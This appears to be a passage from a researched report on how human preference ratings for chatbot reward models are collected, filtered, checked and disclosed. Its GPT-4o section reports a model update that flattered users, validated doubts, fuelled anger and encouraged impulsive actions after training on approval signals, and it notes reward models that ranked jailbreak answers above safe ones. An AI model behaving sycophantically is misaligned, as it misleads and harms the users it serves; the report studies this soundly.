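Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) calculated limits of this kind for graphic design, using a preference dataset called *TASTE* that is unrelated to the test of research proposals. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared images from four AI models on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The five designers in each group were unanimous on only 17.3% of pairs, and split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

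On average, a designer agreed with the majority of the five 74.1% of the time. The researchers treat this as the ceiling for a model that imitates one designer, but it is too high because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Agreement falls to about 60% if each designer is compared only with the other four and ties count as half an agreement.

The researchers' other limit is 76.7%, the score of a model that is right on every clear pair and guesses on the 3–2 splits. This limit isn't strict either, because a model can learn which way a panel leans. Their own best model matched the majority on 60% of the 3–2 splits, while the calculation assumes 50%.

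That model scored 61.1% overall, and nine existing systems scored between 49.9% and 54.3%. Disagreement among the designers doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the best model was wrong on about a third of the pairs that all five agreed on.

Even if disagreement between raters strictly limited a reward model's measured accuracy, the model could still be better than that measurement suggests. Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time and makes random mistakes. A reward model that always identifies the better answer will match the raters only 75% of the time, because the test counts their mistakes against it. A model trained on thousands of these flawed labels could therefore judge better than any of the people who supplied them. But if the labels come from two groups with different preferences, there may be no single correct ranking to learn.

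Accuracy alone also doesn't determine how useful a reward model is for training, because it depends only on the order of the scores. One reward model might score three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the answers identically, but the first barely separates them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training slows down when the scores of a model's likely answers are close together, however accurate the ranking. In its experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes led to better results than a more accurate one, or even the true reward. Low accuracy still matters, because it makes the trained model more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

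### Telling mistakes from camps

A company needs to know why its raters disagree before it can choose a remedy. Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which most designers prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found fewer cycles than random voting would produce and concluded that the designers weren't divided into factions with incompatible tastes.

The conclusion is too strong, because raters can disagree without their majority votes forming a cycle. If five designers belong to two camps, each with its own fixed ranking, one camp has at least three members, so the majority always follows that camp's ranking and there are no cycles. The 60–40 vote on short and medium answers has no cycle either.

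A better test is whether the same raters side with each other across many pairs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for training models on differing values, recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and with what confidence, before deciding how the model should handle the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some people have no preference to record, in which case methods for preserving differing values would preserve noise.

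### Adjudicating disputes or dropping them

Adjudication by a senior reviewer works well for mistakes. If two raters disagree about a landlord's deadline for returning a deposit, a lawyer can look it up. But at most a quarter of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues examined involved errors, so the reviewer would often be ruling on length, format or tone. Unless the guidelines had a rule for the case, the reviewer's taste would be recorded as the correct answer.

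Another common practice is to drop disputed items. NVIDIA left the items with the most disagreement out of its public release of HelpSteer2, which contained about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs. Simulations in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) support the practice for random error, because reward models made worse choices when noise was added to labels with known right answers. However, the simulations did not include camps of raters with different preferences. When a pair that divides two camps is dropped, the reward model's prediction for that pair is based on other pairs, and it may still be confident.

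*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters by training models on the results. In the study, 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany, rather than experts, rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers trained seven models of up to 14 billion parameters and used an AI grader to score how toxic the models' answers were.

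| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed was by far the worst method, partly because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers and little data was left. Keeping every rating also supplied roughly three times as many examples as keeping one per answer. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because each leaves at most one label per answer, and averaging still did much better. Three people rating on a five-point scale often produce no majority, and majority voting hardly improved on using a single rater.

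Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their result supports this for toxicity, but it doesn't show that the trained models kept the minority's views. Each method still produced one model with one way of answering, and less toxic answers might have pleased both groups or only one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that methods designed to respect differing values can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

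Training on majority labels can also make a model overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found this in a model that labels online posts as hateful or merely offensive, but only hypothesizes that it also happens in reward models. Zhang and colleagues had already found some evidence that it does. One of their reward models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most raters called a tie. When raters had strong and opposite preferences, the gap was 1.34 points, much closer to the gap for agreement than for a tie. Training on every rating separately made the scores less extreme, but they still didn't distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

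### Modelling raters, groups or the spread of opinion

A developer can keep raters' conflicting preferences separate by training a model for each rater or group. When Ali and colleagues did this for different groups, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The effects were small but consistent across the seven models.

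The method can therefore pass on a group's judgements, but demographic groups are a crude way to sort raters by opinion. Raters within each group agreed little about toxicity, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model for conservatives would still average over conservatives who disagree. Modelling individual raters avoids that, but each rater must judge enough answers to reveal a pattern, and Ali's participants judged only five each.

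A reward model can instead predict a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two kinds of judgement without labelling which was which. They tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts.

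Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. The version that predicted the probability of each possible score preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13%. A harmful answer may be very helpful by one standard and terrible by the other, and this cautious rule is based on the terrible score. Accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers tested the reward model's choices and did not train a chatbot on them.

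Zhang and colleagues used similar methods to detect disputed pairs. They measured how often a model rated a disputed pair as more divisive than a pair raters agreed on, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best models that predicted a spread scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and the best one on MultiPref also predicted raters' choices as well as an ordinary model did. These models may detect disputes well enough to choose pairs for a person to check, but they would miss many.

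Comparisons alone don't show why raters disagree. A 60–40 split could mean that nearly everyone finds the answers almost equal, or that two camps hold strong and opposite views. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in reward models that predict an average and a spread. Doubling both values gives the same predicted choices, so the choices alone can't show which values are right. The method adds rough labels for individual answers, such as good, normal or bad, to settle this.

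Developers who can predict the spread must also decide what the chatbot should do with it. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have tried to make a model's answers match the distribution of people's values, although many have measured the mismatch.

### Letting users choose

If users can tell the chatbot whether they want a short or a thorough answer, all of them can get what they prefer, whereas a single default would satisfy only 60%. Letting users choose is the best remedy for differences over length, format and tone, which are common in the disputes Zhang examined. It doesn't suit errors of fact, and it works badly when the wrong choice could endanger the user. For example, someone in a suicidal crisis shouldn't have to choose between two psychiatrists' views of a good reply.

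When a request is unclear, the chatbot can ask what the user meant, but AI graders may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that a grader gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear request, and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification. A company that chose models by such scores would tend to reject one that asks such questions.

After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it promised users more choice and said it was working on letting them select from several personalities. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default couldn't suit them all. But choice would not have fixed the original problem, since many people like being flattered.

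### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

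Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced model designers, who were experts in OpenAI's guidelines for the model's behaviour rather than in medicine or law, also talked to it at length. Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dispelled their unease.

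OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

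Users' approval had served both as a reward during training and as evidence for the launch. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. A trial with more users would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, while the designers were judging whether it behaved as OpenAI intended.

The episode doesn't show that experts should always overrule users, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal, because it changed several things at once. But a vague complaint from people who know the guidelines well was easy to investigate. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over such concerns even when user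 trials look good.

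## How are raters selected, supervised and checked?

A company can keep many mistakes out of its preference data by choosing raters carefully and checking their work before training on it. NVIDIA has documented this process unusually well for two public datasets. For commercial chatbots, most of the evidence comes from leaked documents and from raters who spoke to journalists or a union.

### Before the first paid task

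Suppliers usually screen raters by credentials first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers for NVIDIA. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual questions. These requirements keep out people who couldn't follow the answers. But a chemist may still be unable to check a proof, and a degree doesn't show how someone will apply the guidelines.

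凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a former journalist, pseudonymously called Katya, who joined Mercor. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV. She then had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. A background check can expose a false work history, and monitoring software can show whether someone is working, but neither measures the quality of a rater's judgement.

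Some projects use qualifying tests. For HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, raters took a training course and could join only if they passed some preliminary assignments. Raters for *Community Alignment*, another preference dataset, first completed ten practice tasks with the same structure as the paid ones, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Such tests identify raters who have misunderstood the instructions, but not those who are careful only when they know they are being tested. The results also depend on who decides the right answers. OpenAI's 2022 screening, for example, partly measured how closely candidates agreed with its own staff.

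Calibration sessions reveal differences in how raters use the scale, such as when one person's 3 is another's 4. But they only help with disagreements that come up in the practice examples. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study still scored boundaries very differently after calibration.

### Hidden test items

Once the paid work starts, companies mix in items whose answers they already know. The most basic of these check only whether a rater is reading. *Play Favorites* (2025), which collected ratings to evaluate models, planted answers that belonged to a different prompt, had the words of each sentence in reverse order, or were missing up to a third of their characters. The study removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark these down and had other people redo their work. Accuracy on the planted items was over 97% in the final dataset. This is good evidence that the remaining raters read the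 answers, but it doesn't show that they applied the guidelines correctly.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied test items for preference data. They argue that an item needs a nearly certain answer and must look like an ordinary task. One of their models shows why certainty matters. Suppose a rater pays attention to a share θ of the tasks and picks at random on the rest, and a share p of attentive raters would choose the expected answer. The rater's chance of choosing it is

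θ × p + (1 − θ) / 2

If p is 0.98, a fully attentive rater gets 98% of such items right, and one who pays attention half the time gets 74%. If p is 0.5, both get 50%, so the item can't be used to distinguish them. Companies therefore have to take their test items from easy cases, and a perfect score is little evidence of how a rater handles the disputed ones. A test item could show whether Rosa and Tim had read the two emails about the landlord, but not which of them was right about "legal advice".

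Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters if test items look like ordinary comparisons, using 90 raters on Prolific. Some test items were realistic comparisons with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every test item right were more accurate on the ordinary comparisons than those who made a mistake, and the gap was larger with the realistic items. An obvious instruction mainly catches people who aren't reading, and a rater who recognises it can pay less attention afterwards.

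Finding enough realistic items is expensive, so Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about. In the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets they tried. But the model may be certain for a bad reason. If it has learned to favour long answers, the test could fail a rater who noticed that the long answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the items, which would help if the experts judge each pair without seeing the model's choice.

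Companies can also test raters on harder cases if they accept more than one answer. For *Play Favorites*, a separate team of experts rated each test item three times, and the researchers counted a rater's score as accurate if it fell within the range of those three ratings. This is fairer to raters, but the test gets weaker the more the experts disagree. If the experts' scores on a five-point scale run from 2 to 5, a rater who picks a number at random will be counted as accurate 80% of the time.

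Short tests can also exclude reliable raters by chance. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled German comments on TikTok for hostility to immigrants, and one candidate was excluded for missing one of three attention checks because the pass mark was 80%. Someone who gets each check right 95% of the time would fail that test 14% of the time. Another candidate passed the checks but was excluded for agreeing very little with the others (a kappa of 0.13) on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The attention checks couldn't show whether that person was careless or had a different idea of what counts as negative.

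### Duplicate ratings at NVIDIA

Giving the same item to several raters catches isolated slips, even on hard items. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's supplier, Scale AI, gave each pair of answers to three to five raters. Each rater chose one of six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). There was no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted raters to look closely at small differences, but raters could mark both answers as invalid.

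The researchers then cleaned the ratings. For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the rest as outliers. If those three still spanned more than two points, they dropped the pair. Finally, they averaged the three ratings, rounded the result, and left out pairs that rounded to zero. The table shows how agreement changed, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

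| Stage | Pairs left | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | about 10,100 | 0.489 |
| Three closest ratings, spanning two points or less | 9,125 | 0.843 |
| Pairs averaging zero removed | 7,118 | 0.878 |

(The first count is an estimate from the 10% of pairs that the researchers say they dropped.)

Wang and colleagues describe the final figure as a sign of good reliability. But it can't be compared with the 0.489, or with unfiltered figures from other studies, because the filter keeps only ratings that are close together. It would produce high agreement even from people who hadn't read the answers. If three people picked among the six options at random, 60 of their 216 possible combinations would span two points or less and pass the filter. Within those 60, the squared gap between two raters would average about 1.5, compared with 8.6 for two ratings drawn at random from all those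 that passed. Weighted kappa would then be 1 − 1.5 / 8.6, or about 0.83, even though the raters agreed no more than chance before filtering.

NVIDIA's raters agreed more than they would have by guessing, with a score of 0.489 before filtering. That score is a better guide to how far two raters agreed than the 0.878, which covers only the labels left after filtering. A reward model trained on the filtered data ranked first among more than 140 on a public leaderboard in October 2024.

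Whether the filter drops a disputed pair also depends on how many people rated it. If four raters give −3, −2, 2 and 3, any three of the ratings span at least five points, so the filter drops the pair. If a fifth rater adds another 3, the three closest ratings are 2, 3 and 3, and the pair enters the data as "much better" for the second answer. The final label doesn't show that two of the five raters strongly preferred the first answer. The filter never drops a pair for disagreement when there are five valid ratings, because at least three raters must favour the same answer, and ratings that favour the same answer differ by at most two points.

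HelpSteer3-Preference used nearly the same procedure for 40,476 pairs and reached a weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.878, but by their description the new figure includes pairs that averaged zero and the old one doesn't, so 0.843 is the fairer comparison. Agreement was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions, where raters needed no special qualification. The filter would push all three groups towards similar figures even if their original ratings had been quite different, so these figures don't show whether specialists agree more than generalists.

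Duplicate ratings can't reveal errors that raters share. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the second answers were better on average or whether raters favoured what they had read last. Showing each pair in both orders would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Written reasons and the people who read them

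Many projects ask raters to explain their choices, which gives a reviewer something to check. HelpSteer3's guidelines required 50 to 250 words on how helpful each answer was, and another 10 to 50 words on the preference between them. If a rater writes that an answer leaves out a deadline that is in its second line, a reviewer can see the mistake immediately. Justifications are less useful for showing whether a preference is real, since most people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they hadn't made. They don't seem to help much with training either. In one of NVIDIA's comparisons, a reward model that learned to write out reasons before choosing scored 88.1 on a standard test, while one that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

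All this writing also gives raters a reason to use a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September report for 404 Media, describes several projects in which contractors help improve OpenAI's models. Some of these projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch people using AI.

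The instructions describe AI detectors as unreliable and tell reviewers not to use them. Reviewers also mustn't use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", looking for signs of AI use such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They mustn't tell raters what made them suspicious, because this would make AI use easier to hide.

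The advice about detectors is sensible, because nobody can yet reliably tell people's own answers from ones written with AI help, as Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) concluded from their review of the research, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* But human suspicion is unreliable too, and on a project this size small error rates affect many people. Suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 70% of those but also 5% of everyone else. They would suspect 350 people who used AI and 475 who hadn't. Innocent contractors will find it hard to defend themselves if nobody tells them why they are suspected.

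Two of the three contractors who discussed OpenAI's projects with Cox said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

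A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described sabotaging the ratings by sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

Cox's reporting is good evidence of the problem and of what reviewers were told. It rests on leaked documents and four anonymous interviews, so it can't show how common AI use or sabotage is. Cox doesn't say whether the fourth contractor ever worked on an OpenAI project.

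### How often do raters use AI?

The closest measured rates of language model use come from people who write free text on crowdwork platforms, not from preference raters. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used one to produce text.

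Their own survey ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and asked researchers what they had seen. Of 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. This is a share of researchers, not of workers, and it leaves out any AI use that nobody noticed. (Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.)

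Paid preference raters could use AI more or less often than this. Clicking on the better of two answers takes little effort, so raters have less to gain from using a chatbot, and specialists paid $100 an hour have more to lose. But checking facts and writing 250 words about each answer take much longer, so a chatbot would be more tempting for those tasks.

If raters copy a chatbot's choices, duplicate ratings may agree more often, which makes the data look better. Suppose two honest raters agree 72% of the time, and 30% of raters follow the same chatbot. Both raters will be copying in 9% of pairs, and those pairs will always agree. If the remaining pairs still agree 72% of the time, overall agreement rises to 74.5%. The copied ratings would carry any biases the chatbot has, even though the company is paying for human judgement.

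Sabotage lowers agreement between raters, so duplicate ratings and hidden test items should catch a rater who always picks the worse answer. A rater who does it only occasionally, or who recognises the test items, is much harder to find. The contractor's doubts about the effect of sabotage are probably justified when several raters judge each pair, because the others will usually outvote a lone saboteur. If only one rater judges each pair, every bad choice enters the training data.

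### Feedback and removal

Feedback can correct a misunderstanding before it spoils weeks of work. *Community Alignment* mostly gave raters further guidance, but also removed more than 350 who had failed several checks, for reasons including continued low-quality work, copied and pasted explanations, and suspected AI use. About one practice task in eleven was an attention test, so a rater doing ten tasks would see only about one on average, which isn't enough to judge anybody. *Community Alignment* also checked results for groups of 500 raters who shared a country and language. These group checks can catch problems that individual tests miss, such as a mistranslated instruction that misleads the whole group.

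Removing raters can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistent raters' errors had pushed the results in a particular direction instead of canceling out. The choice of whom to remove can therefore matter as much as a rule in the guidelines, though the change doesn't show that the filtered verdicts were right.

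Removing raters is most defensible when they have failed on clear cases. Removing those who disagree with the majority will also remove careful raters with unusual views. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends asking whether a clearer task would resolve the disagreement or whether the task depends on personal judgement. A company that asks this before dismissing anyone may find that its instructions are at fault.

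### Time limits, training and unfamiliar subjects

Even careful raters can give poor feedback if their job doesn't allow careful work. In September 2025 the Guardian journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company whose staff rate Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI Overviews of search results. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the article. Google told the Guardian that these ratings help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

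One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of around 500 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading two such answers takes four minutes. If they contain 20 factual claims between them, the remaining 11 minutes allow about half a minute to check each claim and no time to write anything down. A rater this rushed will probably check the claims that look doubtful and trust those that sound confident, which rewards the model for sounding confident.

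Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had less than a week's training. Her managers first told her to put quality before quantity and later told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in. A rater on a team that included specialists said he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to judge, including one on astrophysics.

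According to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites, Google told contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise and should rate the parts they understood, with a note about the rest. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA told raters to skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Google's rule produces some ratings from people who can't tell whether an answer is right. NVIDIA's rule avoids those ratings, but a reward model trained on the data has to judge answers about medicine and law using what it learned from other topics. Raters also have to decide what counts as advice, so under NVIDIA's rule Tim might skip the email about the landlord while Rosa rates it.

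These complaints seem to be common in the United States. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. It found that 87% were regularly assigned tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Workers also complained that evaluation metrics were unclear, which makes it hard to learn from a poor score.

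The union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, and data work covers much more than preference feedback. The survey also relied on workers' own reports and did not measure their mistakes. Still, a company that halves the time for each task causes some of the errors it then pays to detect through hidden tests and second reviews. Better-paid specialist projects can have some of the same problems. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days of her starting. When it offered her another, the induction began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening.

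### Judging, or guessing what the reviewer wants

Close checking gives raters a reason to predict the reviewer's opinion instead of forming their own. Suppose a rater thinks answer B is better but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A. If the company scores raters by how often they match the majority, A is the safer choice. If enough raters reasoned this way, agreement would rise even though nobody's judgement had improved.

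Under prescriptive guidelines, raters can reasonably imitate a reviewer who knows the guidelines well, because their job is to apply those guidelines. Imitation does harm when the reviewer's taste differs from the guidelines, or when the guidelines leave the decision to the rater. Trying to satisfy reviewers also does harm when raters spend effort on appearances. For example, a contractor who knows that reviewers look for AI-style punctuation may rewrite an honest explanation to seem more human.

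When two GlobalLogic raters disagreed, they held a consensus meeting to settle the difference. One worker told the Guardian that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal interviewed, said such meetings can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. One worker's account doesn't show how often bullying happened, and the final ratings wouldn't reveal it because they would show two raters in agreement.

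Research on incentives suggests that raters adjust their effort to how they are checked. In the theoretical model by Liu and colleagues, a rater earns a bonus for passing a test and saves effort by working only as carefully as the pass mark requires. Adding test items measures that effort more precisely, but it also lets the rater aim closer to the pass mark. Raters may also respond to what they think the ratings are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites earlier findings that people who believe they are shaping a learning system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have.

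The HelpSteer3 data may reflect the suppliers' influence on their raters. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear verdicts, with scores peaking near −2 and 2, while those from Translated, which supplied raters for the multilingual questions, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to be decisive. They also point out that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Lambert lists the broader question of whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values as still open.

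To test the effect of policing directly, a company could randomly assign raters to two groups, one scored on matching the majority and the other only on test items with clear answers. It would then compare both groups' ratings with answers that specialists had checked at length. A cheaper step is to save each rater's first choice before any meeting or review. If junior raters nearly always switch to the senior person's answer, even on items where a later check shows the junior rater was right, the meetings are raising agreement but lowering accuracy.

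## How can outsiders audit the instructions and the ratings?

The companies that check their raters' work also decide how much of it anyone else may see. An outsider who wanted to know whether a chatbot's training followed its maker's stated rules would need four things:

- **The guidelines, with the date of every revision.** A rating that breaks today's rule may have followed last year's.
- **A description of the raters.** This would include their qualifications, countries, languages, training and pay.
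- **Each rating before merging, with an anonymous number for each rater.** A 4 and a 2 average to the same score as two 3s.
- **Agreement figures by topic, before any filtering.** Suppose raters agree on 80% of cooking questions and 50% of political ones. If nine tenths of the data is about cooking, overall agreement is 77%, and the political disputes disappear from view.

The auditor would also want to know the reasons for choices such as how many people judged each answer, which raters the company removed, and how it combined the scores. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give these reasons only in part or not at all.

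Asking the AI company for its instructions may not be enough, because data suppliers write instructions too. When a list of trusted and banned websites for work on Claude leaked from the data company Surge AI, Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list. Surge reportedly drew it up independently (Tom's Guide, *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*).

### What the companies publish

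The table shows what two makers of leading chatbots appear to have made public by December 2026, next to NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset.

| What an auditor needs | OpenAI | Anthropic | NVIDIA (HelpSteer3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater guidelines | Excerpts from 2022 and 2023 | Instructions from early research, possibly out of date | Yes, for this dataset |
| Who the raters were | A survey of 19 raters from 2022 | Almost nothing beyond the use of staff and outside suppliers | Number, countries and required qualifications |
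| Individual ratings | For HealthBench, an evaluation, but not for training its chatbots | Not for current models | Up to three per pair, after outliers were removed |
| Agreement by topic | Not for training data | Not for current models | Yes, but after filtering |

OpenAI released each physician's labels for HealthBench, so Borgohain and Mariathas could test whether specialty, strictness or missing context explained the physicians' disagreements. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same analysis on the preference data used to train ChatGPT.

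The broadest comparison of companies comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of them concern data made by people: where the company gets it, what instructions it gives, and how it pays and protects the workers. OpenAI scored zero on all three in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, with the entry "Not disclosed" each time. (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that helps run the index.)

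Anthropic also scored zero on all three. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company publishes wellbeing standards for crowd workers but not their pay. The assessors gave no credit for the instructions in its early RLHF research because they couldn't tell whether raters still used them. For current practice, the public has descriptions like the one in Anthropic's *Model training notice*, which lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy as examples of what reviewers judge. An auditor can't learn from that list what a reviewer should do when a helpful answer is slightly inaccurate.

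IBM did far better, with 95 points out of 100. That is the sum of the highest scores Wan and colleagues recorded in the index's three domains, so IBM must have met every indicator on how it built its model, including the three about human data. But full marks don't guarantee that outsiders can read the rater guidelines. A company can earn the point for labour practices by saying it doesn't know what they are, and in the 2024 edition several companies gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour.

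Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall must come from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had tightened others. The share of companies approached that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and the new indicators can't explain that as easily.

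### The promise about reviewers

OpenAI does not appear to have kept its February 2023 promise to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers. Its entry in the 2025 index doesn't even list the countries where its data workers live. OpenAI released data from its collective alignment project in 2025, but the data describes members of the public it consulted about the Model Spec, not the people paid to rate ChatGPT's answers.

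The survey of 19 InstructGPT raters doesn't fulfil the promise either, since OpenAI published it a year earlier. But it shows that such a disclosure is possible without naming anyone. A table of reviewers' countries, age bands and fields of work would take half a page. Researchers could see from it which groups' judgements were missing, though it wouldn't prove bias, because a rater's nationality doesn't determine how they rate an answer about abortion.

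### What research papers leave out

Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that most major RLHF papers did not mention agreement between raters in their methods sections. Jafari and colleagues want every evaluation study to report rater agreement, and developers to disclose which expert perspectives shaped a deployed system.

A much larger audit suggests that the problem extends beyond RLHF. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 26 kinds of detail from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025, which described 2,667 separate rating or labelling tasks. The papers often reported how researchers recruited people, what expertise those people had and how much they labelled, but often left out training, pay, language proficiency, how researchers settled disputes, and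 the agreement figures themselves. These gaps were especially common in studies that evaluated models, although reporting improved over the period.

To check the extraction, people read 41 papers and recorded the same details. Their agreement before discussion was low, with an alpha of 0.585, and the best model reached 0.606 against the final, agreed answers. Some individual entries are therefore probably wrong. Careful readers often disagreed about what a paper had reported about its raters, which may itself be a finding.

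### Reading values back out of the ratings

If a company releases its preference data but not its guidelines, researchers can use three methods to try to work out what the raters were rewarding.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi and colleagues (2024) used a list of values drawn from philosophy and ethics to label 6,501 preferences. They trained a classifier on those labels and ran it over three datasets, including Anthropic's public collection of helpful and harmless conversations. Information values, such as knowledge and wisdom, were the most common, while wellbeing, justice, and human and animal rights were the rarest.

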